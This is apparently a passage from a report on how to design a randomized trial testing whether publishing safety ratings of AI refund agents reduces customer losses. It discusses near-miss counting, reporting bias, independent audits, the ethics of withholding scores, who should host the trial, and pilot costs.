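Near misses can mislead because better safeguards can increase them. If a company starts requiring an employee to approve refunds, some mistakes that would have cost money become near misses, so the count rises while losses fall. Researchers should count every wrong refund the agent attempts, blocked or not, and record actual losses separately. They can also check whether, among systems with unpublished ratings, those with more wrong attempts later suffer more losses. Without that link, a fall in near misses would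 be weak evidence that publication prevents harm.

Publication may also change how many incidents companies report. Suppose 4% of systems in both halves of the trial suffer a loss, and companies with unpublished scores report half their losses. If companies with published scores worry more about their reputations and report only 35%, the recorded rates will be 2.0% and 1.4%. Publication will appear to have cut harm by 30% even though it prevented no losses. It could also look less effective than it is if a bad score leads a company to search its records more thoroughly.

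Tu and colleagues sent nurses employed by the study to review patient records, rather than relying on hospitals' own data. An AI trial could have independent reviewers check a random sample of transactions from every system, using the same rules and without knowing whether the system's score was public. This would cost more than using companies' incident reports, but without it researchers could mistake a change in reporting for a change in safety.

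### Withholding scores and running the trial

Keeping scores secret is hard to justify if researchers already know that publishing them prevents harm. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that a trial run mainly to measure an effect can ethically delay treatment only if there is genuine uncertainty about the benefit. That uncertainty exists for AI ratings, and publication also has risks, since a company can lose customers over a wrong score.

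Some individual faults involve much less uncertainty. If a test shows that an agent reveals customers' bank details, the rater should tell the company immediately, even if the company's score is unpublished. The rater should decide in advance which faults warrant a warning, and keep the warned companies in their original groups for the analysis. The warnings may make the effect of publication look smaller, but protecting customers matters more than measuring that effect precisely.

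Promising to publish the remaining scores later could make the trial easier to accept. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, list this kind of social acceptability among the usual arguments for staggered introduction. But the promise should depend on the results, because a score that proves useless or harmful should remain unpublished.

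A regulator could run the trial, as Maharashtra's did, and might be able to require companies to provide data. An online marketplace could better study whether customers switch in response to the scores, because it controls which buyers see them. Insurers are the best hosts for a first trial of refund agents, since they already have business customers and claims records. But a single insurer may have too few customers with such agents, and it has a commercial reason to keep a useful score to itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers form or support a joint research body on AI safety, similar to IIHS. Such a body could recruit customers from several insurers.

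An independent team should assign the groups and keep the unpublished scores confidential. If insurers could see those scores, they might use them to set premiums, and the companies would then be responding to their ratings. The team should also publish its analysis plan before the trial, as Jones and colleagues did. That would make it harder to hide an unfavourable result or to choose a favourable outcome measure afterwards.

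Testing would be expensive. At the earlier rate of two minutes per answer, people would need about 15,200 hours per round to check 200 answers from each of 2,280 systems, so frequent updates would require AI graders.

Before paying for the full trial, the team could run a pilot with about 200 systems. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilots to estimate variability, recruitment and dropout rather than the size of the effect. The team could also use the pilot to measure how often wrong refunds happen and to find out whether companies will share their transaction records.
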